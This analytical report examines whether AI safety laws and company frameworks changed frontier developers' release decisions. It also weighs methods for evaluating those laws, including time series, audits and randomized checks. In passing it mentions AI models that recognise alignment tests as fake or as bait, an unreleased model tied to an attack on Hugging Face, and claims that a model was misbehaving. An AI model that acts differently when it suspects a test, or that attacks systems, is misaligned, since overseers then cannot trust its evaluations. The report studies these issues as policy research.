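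Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

OpenAI's own caution is the strongest rival explanation. In the same announcement, it attributed the "phased release" partly to uncertainty about what its tests might have missed. So it might have released the model in stages anyway, but probably not to a government-approved list of companies. Its framework doesn't explain the list, because OpenAI had rated the model below "Critical", the framework's highest level for hacking ability. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*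 (2026) reported that the restrictions ended in early July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model. Government pressure is the best explanation here too, although the administration had not yet finalised its standards for releasing such models.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. The protections followed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic added classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing the huge files would take longer.

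Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it had not determined whether the model needed it. It described the step as a precaution that its policy allowed. The step may have been less voluntary than this description suggests, because the policy required the higher standard for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

The claim that the framework mattered passes its hoop tests easily. The policy already covered these weapons, and the new protections closely matched its standard. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had also started preparing them before Opus 4, when its best model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7. The strongest rival explanation is reputation, because Anthropic presents itself as a careful company and could expect credit for the announcement. But a company that wanted only good publicity could have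 chosen a less burdensome measure than the classifiers, which used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions.

The framework probably determined which protections Anthropic built and when it started work on them. But even without the framework, Anthropic might still have released Opus 4 only with strong protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk under its own Preparedness Framework and activated the safeguards for that level. It said it did this as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that the product met the threshold for the rating, which was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

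In June, OpenAI had outlined its preparations for a High rating, so it did not invent the safeguards for this launch. But Anthropic had announced its ASL-3 protections only two months before the launch, and a rival that released a similar product without comparable protections would have looked careless. The framework gave OpenAI a ready-made set of safeguards, but OpenAI still had to judge whether to apply them, and competition and reputation may also have influenced that judgement.

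In these two cases, the companies took costly precautions before any of the four laws required them, though they may have expected legislation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the law caused a similar decision today.

### A restricted release that the framework did not require

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

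The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report of its test results, says in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", although it looks like a framework stopping a dangerous release. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed four kinds of risk: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. Hacking was not a separate category, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

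The claim that the framework required the restriction therefore fails a hoop test. The footnote is especially credible because leaving it out could have earned Anthropic praise for its policy. The policy may still have helped indirectly, by making the company test the model and write up the results.

Anthropic said it held back general release because wide access could help attackers as well as defenders. The strongest alternative explanation is the computing power the model required, since Anthropic also described it as very expensive to serve and wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. By June the company was selling Fable 5 to the public, after testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. That sequence fits a company waiting for better safeguards against hackers, but it also fits one waiting for a model that was cheaper to run. Fear of misuse was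 probably the main cause, but cost alone may have been enough to delay a general release.

SB 53 was in force by then, but it did not prohibit a public release. Anthropic included tests related to its Frontier Compliance Framework in the system card, so the law may have affected what the company reported.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

The best evidence for a framework's influence comes from GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model's hacking ability. Under the framework, a Critical model can do one of two things:

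- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It added monitoring during training and testing, and said the framework guided it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It released the model two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

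OpenAI published the framework in December 2023, long before Astra existed, so it could not have written the rule to fit the decision. OpenAI's actions also closely match the model's Critical rating. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and OpenAI paused only the work that lacked them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the pause may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

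The strongest rival explanation is July's Hugging Face attack, which embarrassed OpenAI and might have led it to tighten security under any framework. After the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them only on 28 August.

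Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to convince investors that business was growing and governments that their models were safe. When OpenAI asked California for a stricter AI law that August, an expert told Fortune that this could help the company look responsible after the attack and hinder competitors.

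Even OpenAI's stated reasons were not entirely consistent. Its announcements focused on hacking ability, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra itself was misbehaving. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far.

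These explanations account for different parts of the decision. The attack caused the two-week pause in training, which began before OpenAI suspected a Critical rating. The framework probably caused some of the additional controls in August and the limits on access in September. OpenAI did not give Astra's original release date in either announcement, so the length of the delay caused by the framework is unknown, but only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release.

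The threat of fines under SB 53 may have reinforced the framework, but OpenAI did not cite the law as a reason and had followed the same framework for ChatGPT agent before the law took effect.

### Alleged breaches and a slow start to enforcement

In February 2026, however, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it hoped would help it regain the lead in AI coding. It was the first model the company rated High for hacking ability. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's framework required against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities.

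OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on substitute tests and expert judgement, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

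OpenAI's interpretation may be sincere, but it published the clarification in the model's safety report, at the same time as the release. The 2026 decision also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent in 2025, when it added the safeguards for a threshold it could not be sure the model had crossed. This time, it could not measure autonomy definitively and went ahead without the disputed safeguards. Commercial pressure might explain the difference, or the company might have had stronger internal evidence the second time. Outsiders can't tell, but the case shows how much a framework's effect depends on who interprets it.

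In September, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is correct, the framework affected Astra's safeguards, but OpenAI neglected some of its reporting duties, much as xAI had when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

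Anthropic faces a similar complaint about Mythos Preview. Version 3 of its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the risks have changed whenever it "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model. It published one on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. The online essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was late, because some partner companies had already been using the model for several weeks and their access probably counted as public deployment. The policy does not define public deployment, so Anthropic could disagree.

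A second deadline is even harder to check. Anthropic has 30 days to publish a discussion after determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. It began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published. Whether it missed the deadline depends on when, if ever, it made that determination. The policy sets no date for making it, so the company could push back the deadline by delaying the determination.

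Anthropic published the discussion, though late, so the delay is weak evidence that its framework has no influence. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex is more serious because it concerns safeguards, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly admitted a breach.

California had a chance to settle the first dispute. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its first known formal demand to OpenAI was a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September, after the Hugging Face attack.

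California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, an old legal claim that does not depend on SB 53. Winning that claim could change how OpenAI behaves, but it would not show that SB 53 had worked.

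### A promise that Anthropic removed

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold, and it promised to pause if it could not make them strong enough. Version 3, published in February 2026, drops the promise to pause unilaterally and now lists the capability thresholds among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

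Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is reasonable, since a pause by one company does little to reduce the risk from its competitors, and the company may lose influence it could have used to promote caution. But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it made the promise, and a commitment to pause matters most when competitors are moving fast.

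The claim that Anthropic loosened the policy because it was about to become inconvenient passes a hoop test. If it were true, we would expect a powerful new model at about that time, and Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in the same month. The company later judged that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but held this view with "less confidence than for any prior model".

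The innocent explanation passes this test too, because executives who had honestly changed their minds about pausing unilaterally would also have been likely to revise the policy when more powerful models made the question urgent. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would need to know what executives expected from Mythos Preview when they approved the change, and whether anyone thought the old policy would require a pause.

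Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some models that it uses only internally. So the company gave up a limit on its own actions but promised more information about them. SB 53 allows such an exchange, as long as the developer publishes and justifies it.

Whatever Anthropic's motive, evaluators can give its old promise only limited credit, because the company removed it before having to keep it. A framework that a company can rewrite may still guide its ordinary decisions about testing and security, but it is much less likely to stop the company from doing something its executives badly want to do.

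### Decisions that nobody announces

All these cases involve models that the companies announced. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training them altogether, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

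Worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist, so these sources may not represent most employees. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more time for security work. An evaluator would want to know which model that was, how long the delay lasted, and whether a framework had required it.

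Some unreleased models were never meant for release. In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily but which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. A researcher who counted every such model as a success for safety rules would overestimate the rules' effect.

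Keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased at the time. A framework that leads a company to cancel a launch may remove only part of the danger if the company keeps running the model internally.

These gaps create selection bias, meaning that the cases outsiders can study differ systematically from the rest. The bias could go in either direction. Suppose that companies make 40 important decisions about their models, and that frameworks change 10 of them:

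- If companies advertise their caution, they might explain 8 of those 10 decisions in public but only 4 of the other 30. Frameworks would then seem to have changed 8 decisions out of 12, or 67%.
- If most of the 10 are quiet cancellations, outsiders might learn of only 2 of them but all of the other 30. Frameworks would then seem to have changed 2 decisions out of 32, or 6%.

The true figure is 25% in both cases. Studying more announcements would not correct the error, because the missing decisions are not missing at random.

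The most useful evidence would be dated release plans from before and after each important safety test, including plans for models that companies never released. If a plan changed soon after a test crossed a threshold, and the minutes showed that executives had wanted to launch on schedule, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the test result changed the plan. Companies have little reason to publish such records, but California's lawsuit could make some of OpenAI's public.

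## How does rapid model turnover affect before-and-after comparisons?

An evaluator needs internal documents to trace a single release decision, but companies seldom publish them. The evaluator can instead measure one outcome repeatedly, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, and check whether it changed when a law took effect. Because almost everything in frontier AI is changing, this method works less well there than it would in a more stable field.

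### What an interrupted time series needs

An interrupted time series is a set of repeated measurements of one outcome before and after a rule. The evaluator fits a line to the earlier measurements and extends it past the rule's start date, as an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. In its simplest form:

outcome = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the rule

"After" is 0 before the rule and 1 from then on, a is the starting level, and b is the prior trend. Any sudden jump is measured by c and any change in slope by d, so both should be close to zero if the rule did nothing.

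Suppose the British regulator had counted gas leaks on the same 100 platforms every month for three years before and three years after the safety case rules began. If equipment had been improving by 3% a year all along, the improvement would appear in b, the trend that predates the law, and nobody would credit it to the law. The Aberdeen economists couldn't separate this trend from the law's effect because their data began after the law did.

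The design has four requirements:

- The unit, such as a platform, stays the same.
- The measure stays the same.
- There are enough measurements on both sides of the date.
- Nothing else that could change the outcome happens at about the same time.

### Twelve launches in eleven months

An AI model is a poor unit for before-and-after comparisons because it is soon replaced. If models launched together count once, Anthropic's *Release notes* and *Claude Platform release notes* list six launches in all of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first Claude 4 models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and twelve between 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and early December. These counts exclude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

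An evaluator could follow "Anthropic's best public model" instead of any particular one. The model fitting that description changed six times in 2026, and Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 after only 12 days. Three days later, the US government's directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and customers went back to Opus 4.8 until July. The evaluator's data would therefore show a dip and a recovery unrelated to SB 53.

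Frequent launches give six points before the law and twelve after it, but these may amount to fewer independent observations. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, for example, came out within about two weeks of each other and belong to one family. If they share training methods and safeguards, they are closer to one observation than to three. Testing more often doesn't help much either, because twelve monthly tests of an unchanged model cover only one model.

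### New versions of the tests

Benchmarks change almost as fast as the models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announces that model family, reports scores on OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 2.1, a second version of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. Test designers usually release a new version when the old one has become too easy for models, so scores tend to drop at the switch even if the models haven't changed. OpenAI's flagship scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3.

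METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons on the original version doubled every four months, and that METR has now added far longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of METR's own account, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

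*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suggests that an evaluator can be fairly confident about a trend within one set of tasks, but much less confident about a jump between scores from the old set and the new one. Testing several models on both sets would help make the scores comparable.

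### Progress changed pace in February

The date of SB 53 may be the worst problem for anyone studying the law. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published in November, gives the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5.

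In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record of 13 models, all tested on one fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. An evaluator who ran an interrupted time series analysis on these figures would find a large change in slope one month after California's SB 53 took effect, and might conclude that the law had made OpenAI's research seven times more productive.

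*gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of research gains at once. It also cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a model released in early 2026 had probably started training before the law applied.

But the same change of pace could distort a safety measure, and the distortion would be much harder to spot. If jailbreaks became easier in 2026, perhaps models' capabilities had advanced faster than their safeguards, and jailbreaks would have become even easier without the law. If jailbreaks became harder, the law may not have been the cause, because smarter models might be better at recognising dangerous requests.

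The size of the break is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the code sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces along the way, but he doubts that the pattern is an artefact.

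Loss also fails to capture much of what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indexes show no break corresponding to the one in OpenAI's loss.

Those indexes also have breaks, at other dates. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, more than a year apart, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Epoch AI also links an acceleration to reasoning models, but found none on one of its four measures. METR thinks AI assistance probably drove much of Anthropic's gain but lacks decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated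 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

| Developer and measure | When the pace changed | New pace compared with old | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, capability index | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2 times | nostalgebraist |
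| Anthropic, capability index | October 2025 | 1.9 times | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI, pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times | Cotra and Denain |

An evaluator who wants to adjust for the pace of progress therefore has to choose a measure first. Depending on the measure, progress appears to have sped up before the law, just after it, or not at all in that period.

### Companies that move before the deadline

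People who know a rule is coming often act early, as British oil companies did before the safety case rules applied. Evaluators call this anticipation, and it usually makes a law look less effective than it is. Suppose attackers succeed in 40% of attempts before the governor signs a bill. A company then tightens its safeguards, and the rate is down to 30% when the law takes effect. If it stays at 30%, the data show no change on that date, even though the law caused the whole improvement.

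The bias can also run the other way. A company might rush out a model before the deadline to avoid the new duties, which would make the last months before the law look unusually bad.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the day Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5, so half of the company's launches that year came when the law's contents were already public. Dropping the months between signature and start date, the standard remedy, would leave only three Anthropic launches as a baseline, too few to estimate a trend. Moving the start of the "after" period back to the signature doesn't work either, because Anthropic's capability scores began to rise faster just days later, in October 2025.

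Even the remaining baseline includes the companies' voluntary frameworks and, from August 2025, the EU's duties. A comparison of the periods before and after 1 January 2026 can therefore show, at best, what SB 53 added to them.

The wait is longer in Illinois. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic would launch models nearly twenty times between the signing of SB 315 and when its audit requirements take effect.

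### Old tests, matched models and longer-lived units

The most obvious fix is to run the same attacks, with the same time limits, on models from before and after the law, so that changes in the test cannot explain any difference in the results.

Old models don't stay available. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its developer platform on 30 November 2026, 14 months after launch. Even a model that is still available may no longer have its original protections, because developers can change filters and monitoring without changing the model. A jailbreak test on an old model today may therefore mostly measure today's filters. Companies could fix this by archiving each major model with its filters and settings, and letting evaluators test them together later.

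Newer models may also respond differently to a frozen test because they recognise it. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. The same test result can therefore mean something different for a newer model, even if the test's wording has stayed the same for years.

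Another approach is to compare models of equal capability, such as last year's flagship and this year's cheap model. If the newer one is harder to misuse, a difference in capability can't be the reason. Evaluators could find matching models using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which puts many models on one scale.

However, general scores can hide differences in the abilities that matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the older GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on a broad index of intelligence, at 55 and 54.8. But on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can demonstrate flaws in complex software, Terra scored 57.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.8%. An evaluator interested in hacking would need to match models on hacking ability, and the matched models might then differ in biology.

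The models that cause the most concern also have no earlier match. The highest score of 2025 on Epoch AI's index was about 155, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached nearly 159 by March 2026. If a law works by making a company delay or leave out a dangerous ability, matching models on capability removes the effect that the evaluator is looking for.

Developers already compare new models with older ones in their own risk assessments. In July, Anthropic noted that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This reasoning is sensible as long as the earlier judgement was right. By September, Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 referred to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Any doubt about an older model also applies to models that were judged against it.

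Companies outlast their models, so an evaluator could instead track one company's practices, such as the number of days between its final test results and a release. The company seems the most promising unit for studying whether a law changed behaviour. But only a handful of companies build these models, SB 53 began applying to all the large ones on the same day, and companies change too. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public for the first time, which could affect its release decisions as much as a law does.

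Safeguards can also outlast models, although developers often rebuild them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a monitor that reasons about a whole conversation, and said it could update some protections without retraining its classifiers. A monthly series of a biology filter's catch rate might therefore combine measurements of quite different systems under the same name.

A continuously updated safety case would handle such changes better. The developer would keep one list of claims, such as "every conversation passes through the filter", and recheck the evidence whenever it changed the model or a safeguard. In September, METR staff did something similar on a small scale for a monitor that blocks risky actions during tests. They listed the claims that would have to hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each and the remaining gaps.

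If a company kept dated versions of such a document, an evaluator could see which claims had become better supported after a law took effect. But the company could quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one, so the evaluator would have to track changes to the claims as well as to the evidence. The evaluator could learn from the document how safe the system was at each date, but not how safe it would have been without the law.

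### Fewer successful attacks, more capable models

Safeguards and capabilities often improve in the same release. OpenAI said its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. But the model also scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5, so it isn't obvious whether the public became safer.

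Suppose an evaluator solves every problem described so far. Attackers got past the old model's safeguards in 20% of attempts and get past the new model's in 14%, a fall of 30%. Over the same period, capability doubled. The risk is roughly:

risk = attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

If the number of attempts stays the same, the result depends on how much more harm an attacker can do with a model that is twice as capable:

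| How harm per success grows | Harm per success | Risk compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 × | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 (30% lower) |
| With the square root of capability | 1.41 × | 0.7 × 1.41 = 0.99 (about the same) |
| In proportion to capability | 2 × | 0.7 × 2 = 1.40 (40% higher) |
| With the square of capability | 4 × | 0.7 × 4 = 2.80 (180% higher) |

Risk falls only if the doubling raises the harm per success by less than about 43%, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43. Nobody knows whether it does, and harm per success may not rise smoothly. If the old model could not quite guide someone through making a pathogen and the new one barely can, harm per success could jump from almost nothing to an enormous amount.

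The number of attempts will probably change too. If a better model attracts 50% more attackers, even the most optimistic row in the table becomes a 5% increase. Defenders who use the new model to repair software would bring that figure back down.

The safeguards' effect is easier to estimate. In every row, risk is 30% lower than it would have been if the new model had kept the old safeguards, assuming the same people would have attacked it. A law that led to the better safeguards would therefore still deserve some credit.

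## Which comparison and testing designs could work for AI rules?

To find out whether a law led developers to build better safeguards, an evaluator needs a comparison group that the law did not cover. Sometimes such a group already exists, and sometimes a regulator has to create one. Researchers have made these comparisons for factory inspections and pollution audits, where they had hundreds of companies to study.

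### Inspections chosen by lot

Workplace inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt, which distorts the evidence in two directions. Inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others because injuries prompted the inspections. But injury rates also tend to drop after an unusually bad year, so inspectors can get credit for a drop that would have happened without them.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator picked some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 eligible firms that were not picked, each matched by industry and region. The inspected firms then had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The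 inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or firm survival.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order the employer to fill them, so a firm's recorded injuries can rise after an inspection that made it safer. AI incident reports have the same weakness, so an evaluator of AI inspections would need a similar independent record.

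Firms in both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the study measured only what an inspection adds to an existing law. It did not measure whether firms behaved better because they feared an inspection. Random inspections of AI developers would have the same limit. They could show whether inspections improve compliance with SB 53, but not what would have happened without SB 53.

### Auditors in Gujarat

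Illinois will rely on private auditors, as the Indian state of Gujarat has done for factory pollution since 1996. Heavily polluting plants there must hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state. As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the going price for an audit was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

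Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state regulator. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
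- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported pollution as within the legal limit when the repeat measurements put it above. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms. Average pollution at the plants in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

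Duflo and colleagues measured how a change in the rules affected the harm the rules were meant to reduce, which none of the offshore evaluations managed to do. They could not tell which of the four changes caused the effect, because they introduced all four together.

Illinois has kept the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer hires and pays its own auditor every year. The fee can't depend on the findings, but a developer that dislikes a strict auditor can hire a different one the next year. Cooley warns companies that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which gives them another reason to prefer a lenient auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors, urgent work on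 other ways to pay auditors, and an independent body to audit the auditors.

The Gujarat experiment's design would be harder to apply to AI audits. A second team can measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney and get a comparable number, but an AI auditor has to judge whether a company "substantially complied" with promises the company itself wrote. After METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Two honest auditors could disagree about such evidence, so a mismatch between their findings would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it was in Gujarat.

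### Too few developers

The bigger obstacle is that there are so few developers. Suppose six large developers come under the Illinois law, and the state randomly assigns independent auditors to three of them. A year later, those three have the best safeguards of the six.

That is the best result the trial could produce. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so if the auditors made no difference, chance would put the best three in the assigned group once in 20 trials. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, with the best three all in the other group, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

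| Developers, split evenly | Ways to choose the group | Two-sided p-value for a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.008 |

A trial with six developers can't reach the usual standard for statistical significance, however well the policy works. Ali's study of six drilling rigs had the same problem. A trial with ten developers could reach that standard, but only if nearly all the results favored the policy, which is rare even when a policy works. Levine and colleagues needed 818 firms to detect a 9.4% fall in injuries.

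Each developer could instead have an assigned auditor one year and choose its own the other, with a coin toss to decide the order. If all six developers did better in the year with the assigned auditor, the p-value would be 2/64, or 0.03. But the two years would be hard to compare, because a company that fixes a weakness after a strict audit keeps the fix the next year, and by then it will also have replaced its models.

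### Random checks inside each developer

A more promising approach is to randomise something each developer has many of, such as the commitments in its framework. A checkable commitment might be "we test every new model for help with pathogens before staff use it widely". If six developers each made 50 checkable commitments, there would be 300 to randomise.

An Illinois auditor could randomly select half of each developer's commitments and examine them closely, for example by rerunning a test or trying to get past a control. For the other half, the auditor would only read the company's records. A year later, a second team that didn't know which commitments were in which half would check all 300. Suppose it found that developers were keeping 135 of the 150 closely examined commitments (90%) and 120 of the other 150 (80%). If close examination made no difference and the commitments were independent,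 a gap at least that large would occur less than 2% of the time.

The commitments are not fully independent, because one careless manager may be responsible for ten of them. A developer caught breaking one commitment may also comply better with the rest, which would shrink the gap and make the audits look less useful than they were. But a sample of only six companies is less likely to be unrepresentative when those six are nearly the whole industry.

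The audit section of the Illinois law doesn't provide for random checks or a second team, but it doesn't forbid them. A developer and its auditor could agree to both for the first audits in 2028. Large developers already pay fees under the law, so if Illinois later wanted to assign auditors itself, it could pay them from a central fund, as in Gujarat.

Voluntary arrangements might start sooner. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If it assigned evaluators to its systems at random, and had two organisations examine some of the same systems separately, outsiders could learn how much an assessment depends on which organisation does it.

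### California's volunteers

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditing. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result.

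SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire a verifier, so comparing verified and unverified companies would be misleading because careful companies are more likely to volunteer. Companies that expect to pass an audit also have a legal incentive to volunteer, since a court may treat the audit as relevant evidence when an AI system has caused harm.

Levine described a similar problem in a federal scheme that recognises safe workplaces. A firm can join only if its injury rate is below its industry's average. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the scheme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some of these firms will have below-average injury rates by luck, and only those can join. The members will therefore all show improvement since they adopted the methods.

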